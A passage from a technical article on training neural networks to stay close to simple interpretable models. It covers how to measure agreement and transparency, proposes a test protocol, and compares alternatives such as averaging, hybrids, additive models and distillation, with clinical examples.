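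The evidence from real data is weaker. Across seven datasets, the penalty raised the average AUC of the mesomorphic network from 0.808 to 0.818. Plain logistic regression averaged 0.820, and CatBoost, the ensemble of trees, averaged 0.829. The penalised network beat logistic regression on three datasets, lost on three and tied on one. On a dataset with 1,636 features, its AUC was 0.752, compared with 0.787 for both logistic regression and the unpenalised network, apparently because validation had selected too strong a penalty.

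A fixed auxiliary model is easier to learn, since the same coefficients apply to every patient. The mesomorphic network's formula always gives its exact prediction, and the penalty makes that formula a reasonable guide to small changes. But on these datasets, logistic regression had about the same average AUC with one formula for everyone.

### Making the network smooth enough to copy

A network can also be made easier for a simple model to approximate without fitting any simple model during training. Dhar, Fong and Motani (2026), in *Teaching the Teacher*, wanted to replace networks with short mathematical formulas. They used symbolic regression, which tries many combinations of features and operations such as addition and multiplication and keeps those that fit best. Formulas fitted to an ordinary network's predictions were often inaccurate. The researchers suspected that the network's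 output changed too abruptly for a short formula to follow.

Dhar and colleagues tried two penalties. The Jacobian penalty is the sum of the squared slopes of the network's output with respect to its inputs, averaged over the training cases. It makes the output change slowly near the data. The Lipschitz penalty limits how much each layer of the network can amplify a difference between inputs, which also restricts the output far from the data. After training with either penalty, they fitted a formula to the network's predictions.

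They repeated this 50 times on each of 20 datasets and scored the formulas by R², the share of the variation in the outcomes that a model explains. The Jacobian penalty raised the formulas' R² by 0.053 on average and the Lipschitz penalty by 0.036. The Jacobian penalty improved R² on every dataset, but three datasets account for more than half of the total gain, and the median gain was about 0.03.

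The network itself can lose far more accuracy. On Californian house prices, its R² fell from 0.771 to 0.628 at the weakest of the five strengths shown for the Jacobian penalty, and for concrete strength it fell from 0.843 to 0.733. The experiments on 20 datasets also included much weaker penalties. The loss matters if the network will still make the predictions, but not if people will use only the formula.

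Smoothness is also an imperfect target. As Plumb and colleagues note, a linear model with large coefficients changes steeply, yet a linear formula describes it perfectly. The Jacobian penalty would flatten it without making it simpler. ExpO would leave it unchanged, because it penalises only the part of the network's behaviour that a local linear formula doesn't capture.

Unlike alignment to a fixed g, Dhar and colleagues' method uses the final formula to make the predictions, so its readers don't need to worry about where it disagrees with a network. But the formula may still be poor. Even with the better penalty, it explained only 4% of the variation in Brazilian house prices and 8% in the dataset on places. The comparison across 20 datasets leaves out formulas fitted directly to the outcomes, so it shows that smoother networks lead to better formulas, but not that going through a network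 is better than fitting a formula directly.

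## Testing whether the aligned network is more transparent

### Why the penalty may simplify nothing

In the ideal case, anyone who could fully explain an aligned network could also explain the network trained without the penalty. Solving the weighted-average formula for the true risk gives

p = (1 + α)h − αg.

For the patient with g = 0.4 and h = 0.5 at α = 3, this gives 4 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.4 = 0.8, the true risk. A doctor already has a short formula for g, so a short, exact description of h would become a short description of p with one more line of arithmetic. If p has no short description, then h has none either, however strong the penalty. By the gap formula, the penalty only shrinks h's departures from g and doesn't change their shape.

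This is a serious objection, but it concerns exact descriptions. Working back from h to p multiplies any error by 1 + α, so someone who can describe the α = 8 network to within 0.05 knows p only to within 0.45. For every patient whose true risk lies within 0.45 of g, g describes that network to within 0.05. A network can therefore be easy to describe roughly even when p is not. A rough description may be enough for a doctor who would treat a patient the same way at a risk of 0.62 or 0.66.

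Real networks also fall short of the ideal, and training with the penalty might find a simpler departure from g. One can check this by fitting small decision trees of the same size to h − g and to the unpenalised network's departures from g, then comparing the share of variation each tree explains. Shrinking all the departures by the same factor doesn't change that share. If the tree explains no larger a share for the aligned network, the penalty has shrunk the opaque part without making it simpler.

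### What a small average disagreement guarantees

If a small departure is all the user needs, the next step is to find out how small it is, and for whom. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts a divergence into a gap between probabilities:

|g − h| ≤ √( D(g‖h)/2 )

mean |g − h| ≤ √( mean D(g‖h)/2 ).

A mean divergence of 0.02 therefore limits the mean gap to √0.01, or 0.1. This limit is fairly tight, since the patient above has a divergence of 0.020 and a gap of exactly 0.1.

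The inequality says much less about individuals. It limits the mean *squared* gap to 0.01, which still allows a gap of 0.2 for a quarter of the patients, or 0.5 for one in 25. For a group that makes up a share q of the patients, the mean gap could be as large as 0.1/√q, if the two models agreed exactly on everyone else. With the stage sizes in the myeloma data, a mean divergence of 0.02 gives these limits:

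| Group | Share of patients | Largest possible mean gap |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 0.10 |
| Stage 2 | 73% | 0.12 |
| Stage 1 | 14% | 0.27 |
| Stage 3 | 13% | 0.28 |
| A rare subtype | 2% | 0.71 |

A gap of 0.71 would make the two models nearly opposite. Nothing suggests that an aligned network behaves this badly, but we can't rule it out from the average.

Moving to another clinic loosens the limit further. If no kind of patient is more than four times as common there as in the test data, the mean divergence is at most 0.08 and the mean gap at most 0.2. If the clinic sees kinds of patients that the test data lacked, there is no limit. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes agreement on a finite set of points from equality on every possible input. A computer can quickly check whether two decision trees are equal by going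 through their leaves, but a neural network has no such list of leaves.

### High agreement can mean little

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Fidelity Isn't Accuracy*, proposes a linearity score for networks that predict quantities. The score is the R² of a linear surrogate against the network's own predictions. Eshbaugh tested it on three public datasets and on artificial data following the curve x·sin(x). In the table, the first three columns of scores are R² against the actual outcomes, and the linear model is an ordinary regression fitted to those outcomes.

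| Dataset | Linear model | Network | Linear surrogate | Linearity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance costs | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Concrete strength | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Californian house prices | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| x·sin(x) | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The surrogate for the insurance network captures 92% of the variation in the network's predictions but none of the network's advantage over the linear model. Eshbaugh goes further and says that this surrogate, with an R² of 0.67, predicted costs clearly worse than the linear model. That figure is almost certainly a mistake, because it matches the linearity score for concrete to four decimal places, and the results tables give 0.78 for the insurance surrogate. On concrete and house prices, the surrogate did do worse than the linear model, by about 0.01.

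These results are roughly as expected, because the best line through a good network's predictions is nearly the best line through the outcomes, as it was for surrogates refitted during training. The line misses what the network learned beyond a linear relationship. For concrete, the surrogate misses a third of the variation in the network's predictions, and a third of 0.86 is 0.29, close to the network's actual lead of 0.28 over the surrogate. So the score measures agreement fairly, but the small share of variation it leaves out can be the whole reason for using a network.

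Eshbaugh tested no aligned networks, but the effect of alignment on the linearity score can be calculated. Aligning the concrete network with its own linear surrogate, using squared error, would in the ideal case raise the score from 0.67 to 0.89 at α = 1 and to 0.97 at α = 3, while the departures from the line would keep exactly the same shape. A higher linearity score after alignment is therefore no evidence against the objection above, and the tree comparison has to use h − g instead of h.

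An average can also hide poor agreement in the region that matters most. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained a network to separate two interlocking crescents of points and picked 50 locations where its predicted probability was close to 0.5. Around each location Burger scattered 3,000 random points, fitted a logistic regression to the network's predictions there, and scored it on another 4,500 points. The score, target-model skill, compares the surrogate with a trivial reference:

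skill = 1 − (surrogate's mean squared gap from the network)/(reference's mean squared gap from the network).

The reference here is a constant, the network's average prediction around that location. A skill of 1 means the surrogate matches the network exactly, and a skill of 0 means it is no closer to the network than the constant is.

| Distance from the location | Share of points | Mean squared gap | Skill |
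|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| Over 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The overall skill of 0.74 mostly reflects points far from the location each surrogate was meant to explain. At the locations themselves, where the network's prediction was about 0.5, the surrogate was off by 0.19 on average. Burger scattered the points widely, which probably made the contrast sharper, and fitted the surrogates after training, so the numbers don't carry over to aligned networks. The method can still be used on them, and patients near the cut-off deserve a separate score because a small departure from g can change their predicted outcome.

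The trivial reference matters just as much. Suppose g predicts 0.52 for everyone and the network's predictions range from 0.47 to 0.57. The gap never exceeds 0.05, but g doesn't show which patients the network predicts are at higher risk, and its skill is zero at best. The stage penalty in the myeloma study has this problem within each stage, where g is the same for everyone and so cannot have positive skill at any penalty strength.

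Agreement in predictions also doesn't show which features drive them. In another of Burger's experiments, on census records, shuffling the values used to fit local surrogates changed the top-ranked feature for 20% of 250 people, compared with 8% when a fresh sample was drawn in the same way. The mean squared gap on other people's records stayed at about 0.0065 throughout. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that one language model can likewise predict another's outputs well without giving the same attributions. Agreement and feature rankings therefore have to be measured separately. The penalty changes the ranking almost by construction, so a changed ranking isn't evidence of closer agreement.

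### The patients on whom the models disagree

The small trees that imitate tree-regularized networks typically match the networks' answers in 85 to 90% of cases, which leaves the other 10 to 15% unexplained.

One answer is that it doesn't matter much, because the tree was only a rough guide and the penalty is meant to steer training towards networks that are easier to inspect. That may be good enough for a researcher who wants a general picture of what a network has learned.

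A tree that agrees with the network on 90% of predictions is a poor explanation for someone investigating a failure. Suppose the network assigns a low risk to a patient who dies within a month, and the hospital finds that the tree and the network disagreed about that patient. The tree then explains nothing about the case. This will happen in more than one in ten investigations, because people don't investigate predictions at random. A doctor who knows the tree is surprised mainly when the network departs from it, so most of the predictions that doctors query will be ones the tree doesn't explain.

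With a fixed g, software can compute g and h for each new patient and mark any prediction where they differ by more than, say, 0.1. The doctor then knows when the formula is a good guide without having to trust an average, although the mark doesn't explain why g and h differ.

The marked patients are also the only ones who could justify using a network, because it adds nothing to the formula where h and g agree. It is therefore worth checking which model was right when they differed. Suppose the two models gave different yes-or-no predictions for 10% of the 812 myeloma patients, and the network was right about 49 of those 81. If both models were equally likely to be right, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 8% of the time. A hospital with this many patients could learn whether the network's departures from the formula are mostly harmful, but would struggle to show that they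 are mildly useful.

### A test protocol

High agreement after alignment could mean only that the network already resembled g, so each measurement below must also be made at α = 0. All the measurements use patients who were not in the training data.

1. **Overall agreement.** Record the mean divergence, the mean gap in probability and the share of patients whose gap is within a tolerance set beforehand, such as 0.05. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, call this last figure coverage and recommend reporting it for surrogates in general.

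2. **Agreement by subgroup.** Repeat the first step for each disease stage, for several age bands and for patients whose predictions are near the cut-off. Patients with missing measurements deserve their own group. Rachidi and colleagues filled in missing blood values with averages, which hides some of the differences between patients and might make the network look closer to g than it is for fully measured ones. Stage 3 probably contributes only about 16 of their 122 test patients, so cross-validated predictions for all 812 would be a better basis.

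3. **Agreement beyond a trivial baseline.** Compute target-model skill against a constant, overall and within each subgroup. For yes-or-no predictions, compare the agreement with the share of the network's more common answer. If the network predicts death for 80% of patients, a rule that always predicts death agrees with it 80% of the time, and an agreement of 90% is only halfway from there to a perfect match.

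4. **The largest departures, one by one.** Give a specialist the records of the 20 patients with the largest gaps, with both predictions but without the outcomes, and ask which prediction looks more reasonable and why. Then search for larger gaps among invented patients. Most invented records may be impossible: when Burger added random noise to five numerical features of census records, 73% of the results broke a physical constraint, usually by including a negative capital gain or loss. Preserving the correlations between features did not help. Explicit limits on each measurement are a minimum.

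5. **Repeated training.** Train ten networks from different random starting points and compare their departures from g patient by patient. If a patient's gap is +0.08 in one network and −0.05 in the next, there is nothing stable to explain. Alignment should shrink the departures and their random variation together, so compare the size of one with the size of the other, and count how many of the 20 largest departures recur.

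6. **People's predictions.** Ask people to predict the network's output, and check whether they do better for the aligned network than for the unpenalised one.

The first five steps need little more than computer time and a day or two of a specialist's work. Together they would show how large the departures are, where they occur and whether they are stable. The sixth takes more effort but is the only one that measures transparency itself rather than something that might lead to it.

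### Asking people to predict the network

No published study appears to have tested whether people can follow a network better after someone has aligned it with a fixed auxiliary model. The ExpO trial by Plumb and colleagues relied on local formulas instead. (A simple program that followed only those formulas also found the task easier with the ExpO network, so part of this test is possible without people.)

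The closest evidence comes from research on updating AI systems. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), online workers made decisions with advice from a classifier whose mistakes followed a pattern, such as being wrong about blue squares. Halfway through 150 rounds, an update raised the classifier's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Teams did better after the update if it introduced no new kinds of error, and worse if it did, even though the classifier was more accurate in both cases.

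This supports the idea behind alignment, that people work better with a model that stays close to one they already understand. But the known model in this experiment was an earlier classifier, not a formula, and the workers learned its weaknesses by experience. The researchers set the error patterns by hand, and tested a training penalty against new errors only in simulations.

Other work gives reason to doubt that understanding a model leads to better decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 people a model with two features or eight, with its coefficients visible or hidden, or no model. All four versions of the model made identical predictions.

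People who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they did not follow its predictions more closely, even though doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate. They were also worse than people who didn't see the coefficients at correcting the model's large mistakes on unusual apartments, which had more bathrooms than bedrooms. In the last experiment, a note pointing out what was unusual about these apartments made that difference almost disappear, so the coefficients had probably distracted people from the apartments.

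The visible two-feature model was about as transparent as a model can be. An aligned network can hardly be more transparent, so the most we should expect alignment alone to do is help people predict the network's output more accurately. The results also suggest that if a hospital shows doctors the formula for g, it should point out unusual patients and large departures from g as well.

To test an aligned network, researchers could teach participants the formula for g and have them practise on ten patients, showing them the network's prediction after each guess. Participants would then estimate the probability the network will give for new patients, and say whether it will be higher or lower than the formula's. The higher-or-lower question would use only patients for whom the networks' predictions differ noticeably from g's, and the same patients for both the aligned and the unpenalised network.

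Alignment should improve the answers to the first question almost automatically, because it shrinks the gap between g and h, which is the error made by someone who just calculates g. The second question is more revealing because, in the ideal case, h − g has the same sign as p − g for every patient, so alignment should make no difference. If people still did better with the aligned network, the penalty would have made the network simpler in some way. Guessing gets half of the answers to the second question right. With 40 people judging 20 patients each, the share of correct answers would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points, or somewhat more because answers from the same person tend to be similar.

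A third question could be how the network's prediction would change if one measurement changed. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) asked people to calculate the outputs of a logistic regression, a decision tree and a neural network, then again for an altered input. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) describes a similar questionnaire for a network that detects students gaming a teaching system. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) presents a network for the same task, with learned weights that are all meant to be readable, but leaves testing it with people to future work.

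The comparison also needs people who never see the formula, because anyone who knows that age and high LDH are bad signs can predict many of the network's outputs without it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests the same people before and after they see the explanation, which is another way to separate what they learned from what they already knew.

Replacing the participants with language models would be much cheaper, but general knowledge is an even bigger problem with language models. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the answers of text classifiers, using test sets in which half of those answers were wrong. A language model that classified every text correctly would score 0.5. Given only the task description and the class names, without explanations or examples, the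 language models scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they reproduced many of the classifiers' mistakes without having seen any.

Adding explanations changed the scores only slightly. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, the average score was 0.712 whether the explanations described dentists in terms of teeth and dentistry or in terms of scholarship and professors. Hiding the class names created a different problem, because an explanation that only revealed the names scored best. Poché and colleagues recommend including this kind of explanation as a baseline and over-sampling the cases that a classifier gets wrong. For an aligned network, the cases to over-sample are those where it disagrees with g.

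## Choosing between alignment, the simple model alone and other designs

An aligned network is one of several ways to get accurate predictions that people can follow. The simplest alternative is to use the simple model g alone.

### The simple model alone

With g alone, a doctor reads the same formula that makes the prediction. Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in 2019, when she urged developers to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions. Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, summarise the argument: explanations computed after training are often unreliable in the settings where people most want them, so developers should build models that are interpretable from the start. An aligned network's SHAP ranking is also computed after training, so Rudin's objection applies to it.

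*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* suggests that on many tasks, choosing a simple model should lose little accuracy, because very different models predict almost equally well. The survey quotes a later remark by Rudin and co-authors that "understandable models have understandable flaws." If a formula based on age and LDH underestimates the risk of a patient with failing kidneys, a doctor who knows the formula can see why.

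Recent comparisons on medical data mostly support this view. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, used a survey of 442,067 Americans to predict who had ever had a heart attack. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.8405, a neural network 0.8432 and the best of ten models 0.8440. These gaps are smaller than the margin of 0.005 they had set beforehand for their statistical tests. Removing two features that tend to follow a diagnosis, such as a chest scan, lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, more than ten times the gap between the best and worst models.

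A small study that finds no difference between models is much weaker evidence than a large one. *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery* compared models on 78 patients, and logistic regression had an AUC of 0.881 against 0.885 for the best alternative. By its own calculation, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.031 or more. Comparing scores from different studies can instead exaggerate the difference between models. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026) gives typical reported scores of 0.78–0.80 for logistic regression and 0.84–0.88 for neural networks, but warns that the studies also differ in diseases, features and sample sizes.

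Real patients' true risks are unknown, so Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, simulated them. The flexible models were tabular foundation models, large networks trained on millions of artificial tables that can predict from a new table without further training. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk have the event. With 200 to 3,000 patients, one of the foundation models, TabPFN-3.5, matched a stabilised logistic regression on calibration in 44 of 48 scenarios and beat it in the other four.

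This supports g less than it appears to. The margin was so wide that in 12 scenarios even the true risks counted as no better than the regression. A model can also be well calibrated while missing large differences between patients, for example by predicting the average risk for everyone. In 1,000 randomly drawn designs, the foundation models had clearly lower calibration error in 25% to 38% of them and clearly higher error in none.

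On some tasks, flexibility pays far more. *XNNTab* (2025) reports these F1 scores, averaged over classes, for four of its seven datasets:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Neural network | XGBoost (many trees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.693 | 0.716 |
| CA | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 | 0.974 |
| CO | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.870 | 0.942 |
| GE | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.632 | 0.638 |

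On CR, the neural network does no better than the simple models. On CA, logistic regression fails badly but a tree comes close to the network, so the problem was the choice of simple model. Both simple models fall far short only on GE. Heile, Seltzer, Rudin and colleagues (2026) write in *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* that single trees match complex models mainly where outcomes are noisy, and that a gap remains elsewhere. The small differences in the myeloma study fit this, because five-year survival is a noisy outcome.

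Alignment has little to offer when the simple model is good enough to use alone or much worse than the network. On CR one could use the regression, and on GE the penalty would pull the network towards a much worse model. It is also worth trying several simple models before concluding that a task needs a network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven interpretable classifiers on 79 datasets and found no stable ranking, and no reliable way to predict from a dataset's characteristics which classifier would do best.

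### Averaging the two models

Suppose g alone is not accurate enough, and a hospital already has an ordinary network that predicts q. It can combine the two directly:

a = (q + αg)/(1 + α).

If q equals the true risk p, this is exactly the best prediction under the alignment penalty. But α is now a setting that anyone can change after training. Writing w = α/(1 + α) for the weight on g, the average is q + w(g − q), and the weight with the lowest squared error on held-out patients is

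w = mean of (y − q)(g − q) / mean of (g − q)².

If the two models' errors are unrelated, w is on average v/(v + b²), which is equivalent to the earlier rule α = v/b². The hospital doesn't have to estimate v and b² separately. With v = 0.02 and b² = 0.01, w is 2/3 and α is 2. Outcomes are noisy, so with 690 held-out patients w has a standard error of about 0.1. One standard error either way corresponds to an α between 1.3 and 3.3. The hospital could also use a smaller w for a group in which g does badly, without retraining.

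The average also lets a doctor see each model's prediction. For a patient with g = 0.4 and q = 0.8, at α = 3, the screen can show 0.40 from the formula, 0.80 from the network and 0.50 combined. An aligned network would give only the 0.50 to compare with g, and calculating the 0.80 from those two numbers would multiply any error in the 0.50 by four.

There is a guarantee too. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so

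|a − g| = |q − g|/(1 + α) ≤ 1/(1 + α).

At α = 8, the average stays within 0.11 of the formula for every possible patient, including kinds of patients missing from the records. An aligned network has no such limit, because its training controls only its average disagreement with the formula.

There is little direct evidence. Billa and colleagues cite a study on artificial data in which small mixtures of different models generally predicted best, but none of those mixtures paired a network with a two-feature formula. Rachidi and colleagues don't report how well the average would have performed on their patients.

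A single trained network could still be better in two situations. The first is when g needs information that arrives too late, such as a genetic test. A network can learn during training to match g from other measurements, whereas the average needs the value of g for each new patient. The second is when the network has too little data to learn well. Blended labels are less noisy, so the network may learn weaker patterns before it starts to fit noise. Kodialam and colleagues' networks benefited from starting out as copies of a logistic regression, although the penalty added nothing afterwards. In the second situation, comparing the aligned network with the average on held-out patients shows whether the network is actually better.

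### A regression with a correction

Another option is to build the simple model's formula into the network. *Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data* (2023) describes a design that insurers use, called the combined actuarial neural network. A direct connection takes the regression's prediction to the output, where the model combines it with an adjustment from a neural network. In *Detection of Interacting Variables for Generalized Linear Models via Neural Networks* (2022), the weights that produce the adjustment start at zero, so the model's predictions match the regression's exactly when training begins.

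In the survival example, the network would add its adjustment N(x) to the simple model's log-odds s. The 80-year-old with an LDH level of 250 has s = 0.7. If N is −0.3, the total is 0.4 and the predicted risk of death is 0.60. The doctor can see that age and LDH contributed 0.7 and that the network subtracted 0.3.

The weakness is that N can undo the formula. The network could learn −0.5·x₁ as part of N, which would cancel the effect of age while the printed coefficient stayed at 0.5. *LiD-GLM* (2026) deals with this by separating the linear part from the correction after training, so that the coefficients have a definite meaning, and by limiting how steeply the nonlinear parts can change. In unpublished results on a highly linear clinical dataset, the model almost exactly reproduced the plain regression. That is reassuring, but training started from the regression and may have stayed there.

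In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) make the correction linear as well. They fit one linear model to a foundation model's predictions over the whole dataset. For each new case, they find similar training cases, fit a second linear model to the first model's errors on those cases, and add the two sets of coefficients. Over 386 evaluations, the method's accuracy was 1.1 percentage points below the foundation model's, and it beat CatBoost in 266. The coefficients show the shared formula and the local change to it, but not why the foundation model treated those particular cases as similar.

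The correction N can also be trained with an alignment penalty. Penalising N² is the same as penalising the squared difference in log-odds between h and g, and it keeps the correction, which remains visible, small.

### Additive models and hand-calculated scores

An additive model replaces each straight-line effect with a curve, so the prediction is f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … and a reader can plot every term. Some versions add a surface for each pair of features. O'Neill, Angus and colleagues (2021), in *Creating Powerful and Interpretable Models with Regression Networks*, learned the terms with small neural networks. On Californian house prices, the squared error was 0.377 for linear regression, 0.309 with curves, 0.208 with curves and pairs, and 0.235 for an ordinary network. Adding another network to correct what the curves and pairs missed raised the error to 0.238. On Boston house prices, though,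 the ordinary network's error was 0.047, against 0.084 with curves and pairs. They used no separate test data and didn't tune the models, so small differences mean little.

An advantage of additive models is that people can find and repair faults in them. Bin Tareaf and colleagues' additive model had an AUC of 0.8430, but at the chosen cut-off it detected 75.4% of women's past heart attacks and 89.0% of men's. They removed the terms involving sex and then adjusted the baseline for each group, which cut the average gap from 12.8 percentage points to 1.0. Using separate cut-offs for men and women, which developers can do with any model, reduced the gap to 1.3 points in the same additive model. Editing the curves therefore made the cause visible but didn't give a clearly better result. The disadvantage of additive models is the amount people have to read, since the eighteen myeloma features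 would give eighteen curves and up to 153 surfaces.

*Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (Georgantas and Richiardi, 2026) restricts the curves to a few steps, so that a person can add up the points by hand. In its score for heart failure, smoking adds 1.1 points, which multiplies the risk at any given time by about three. On a cardiovascular dataset, the method's AUC was 0.786, against 0.782 for logistic regression and 0.801 for XGBoost. It did worse on house prices, with an error of 7.25 against 6.06 for XGBoost.

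### Sending only the hard cases to a black box

A hybrid uses a simple model for some cases and a black box for the rest. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) defines a hybrid's transparency as the share of cases that the simple model handles. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) points out that developers can then measure the trade-off between accuracy and transparency, which Rudin had called a myth.

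Heile and colleagues use a sequence of small trees. Each branch either gives an answer or passes the case to the next tree, and the last tree passes its unanswered cases to the black box. Training minimizes the number of errors plus a penalty η for every case passed to the black box and a further penalty for every split. For a branch with 100 patients and η = 0.05, passing them all to the black box adds 5 to the total, so it is worthwhile only if the black box makes at least six fewer errors than the branch would. On a bicycle dataset, the resulting model had two trees with 13 branch ends in total, three of which led to the black box.

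Most users of a hybrid get a complete explanation, while an aligned network gives everyone an approximate one. But the hybrid's black box handles the hardest cases, so explanations are missing where mistakes are most common. Heile and colleagues report that the black box's error rate on those cases can be more than ten times the simple model's error rate on the rest.

Readable decisions may also be missing for particular groups. In *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) compare the share of people the simple part handles in each group, and measure the largest gap. They show a hybrid that predicts reoffending with three readable rules and a random forest. Two rules apply to people aged 30 or over with at most three previous crimes, and one to people aged 24 to 30 with more than five. The random forest handles everyone else, so nobody under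 24 gets a readable decision. In their experiments, limiting the gap during training reduced it considerably, with little effect on accuracy.

### Simple models that learn from a network

Distillation in its usual direction can also produce a readable model, with the network as the teacher. The difficulty is that one linear formula can't copy a strongly nonlinear teacher. Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026), in *Interpretable AI with local distillation*, therefore fit a new formula for each case:

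1. Give every training case a weight that is larger the closer the teacher's prediction for it is to the teacher's prediction for the new case.
2. Add the new case itself, with the teacher's prediction as its outcome.
3. Fit a linear regression to the weighted cases, and use it to make the prediction.

Local distillation is more useful when the teacher is much more accurate than a single linear formula. If the teacher is no more accurate, the method uses the single formula for every input. On a dataset of cars' fuel economy, the squared error was 10.81 for the single formula, 5.25 for the teacher and 5.59 for local distillation. Across 17 datasets, local distillation typically recovered 94% of the teacher's advantage over the single formula.

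The accuracy doesn't guarantee meaningful coefficients. For a typical car, the added case has about 17% of the combined weight of all the training cases and sits exactly where the formula has to predict, so part of the accuracy comes from copying the teacher's answer. Choosing neighbours by predicted outcome can also mislead. Suppose very low and very high blood pressure are equally dangerous. Patients at both extremes have the same predicted risk and so become neighbours, and a straight line through the two groups is flat. The formula would then give blood pressure a coefficient near zero, even for a patient whose blood pressure may be life-threatening.

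Craig and colleagues refit each formula with small random disturbances and report how often each feature stays in the formula. This identifies unstable coefficients, but it wouldn't reveal the blood-pressure error, since the neighbours stay the same in every refit. The formulas can also be long. In a study of 17,322 genes, the median formula used 94 genes, and typically only 15 of them stayed in more than 90% of the refits.

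Suh and Jha instead distil a network into a single set of logical rules. Their student, a differentiable logic network, turns measurements into yes-or-no conditions, combines them with operations such as AND and OR, and counts the votes for each answer. The operations are gradual during training, so ordinary methods can adjust them, and strict afterwards. For one patient with hepatitis C, the model counted eight votes for disease and seven for health, and a reader can trace each vote back to a few blood tests.

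Distillation uses the same two-part training objective as alignment, but trains the simple model to agree with the neural network. It raised accuracy from 59.4% to 74.9% on a liver dataset, while every version lowered accuracy on a stroke dataset. On two datasets the student beat its teacher, which suggests that the soft labels acted partly as regularization. But the main reported gains come from choosing the best of four versions separately for each dataset. Averaged over all 20 datasets, the four versions changed accuracy by between −0.6 and +0.9 percentage points, so a developer who had to choose one version in advance should expect little improvement.

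### A decision procedure

The choice depends on four things that a developer can find out before putting anything into use.

1. Ask what the user must be able to check. Someone who has to recompute a prediction by hand needs g, a points score or a small tree, and no aligned network will do. Someone who only needs to know how far a prediction lies from a familiar formula can use an average, a correction or an aligned network.
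2. Measure the accuracy gap between the ordinary network and g on held-out patients, with a 95% interval, and decide beforehand how small a gain is too small to matter. Include the average of the two in the comparison, because it can beat g even when the network alone does not. If the intervals for both lie below the threshold, use g. An interval that extends to both sides of the threshold means that the data can't settle the question, and g is then the safer choice because people can inspect it.
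3. Repeat the comparison with half the training data. If the network improves a lot when the other half returns, its random error is still large and a pull towards g may help for now. With plenty of data the best α approaches zero, so alignment has to justify itself by transparency alone.
4. Use the test protocol to find out how large the disagreements are and where they occur. If a small tree can describe them, add what it finds to g. If the network's departures are useful but have no short description, use the average, unless g needs information that arrives too late or the aligned network is clearly more accurate.

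Suppose a lymphoma clinic wants to predict at the first visit whether a patient will relapse within two years. Its doctors trust a score based on age, LDH and a genetic test, but the test takes two weeks. The clinic has test results for 1,500 past patients, and 20 routine measurements that are available immediately. It decides that a network must lower logistic loss by at least 0.005 to be worth using.

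| Model usable at the first visit | Loss on held-out patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on age and LDH | 0.600 |
| Ordinary network | 0.597 |
| Average of these two | 0.590 |
| Network aligned with the full score | 0.580 |

The aligned network beats the regression by 0.020 (interval 0.010 to 0.030) and the average by 0.010 (interval 0.005 to 0.015). This advantage is plausible because the score's predictions use the genetic test, so they are more informative labels than a single relapse or recovery. With half the patients, the ordinary network's loss rises to 0.615, so its random error is still large.

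When the test results arrive, the network's early predictions differ from the score by 0.09 on average, but by 0.25 for the one patient in twelve with a high-risk mutation, which routine blood tests can't reveal. The doctors need to know when to wait for the test, and the clinic can tell them to wait whenever a high-risk mutation would change the treatment. They don't need to recompute the early prediction, so alignment is a good choice here. A second network trained to predict the score could replace the score in the average, but then no part of the average would be readable.

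Suppose a heart-failure service has 40,000 records and a four-item score. Nurses use the score to decide who gets a home visit, and they must be able to justify each decision to the patient on paper. The loss is 0.418 for the score and 0.412 for an ordinary network. The gap of 0.006 has an interval from 0.0045 to 0.0075, all below the service's threshold of 0.010. The average of the two models does no better than the network. With half the records, the network's loss is almost the same, and the rule α = v/b² gives a strength of only about 0.2.

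A small tree explains about half of the variation in how the network's predictions differ from the score's. Most of it comes from the one patient in ten with kidney disease, whose risk the score underestimates by 12 percentage points. Adding kidney disease as a fifth item lowers the score's loss to about 0.4145. The service should use the five-item score, because a strongly aligned network would be less accurate than the ordinary one and the nurses still couldn't work out its predictions on paper.
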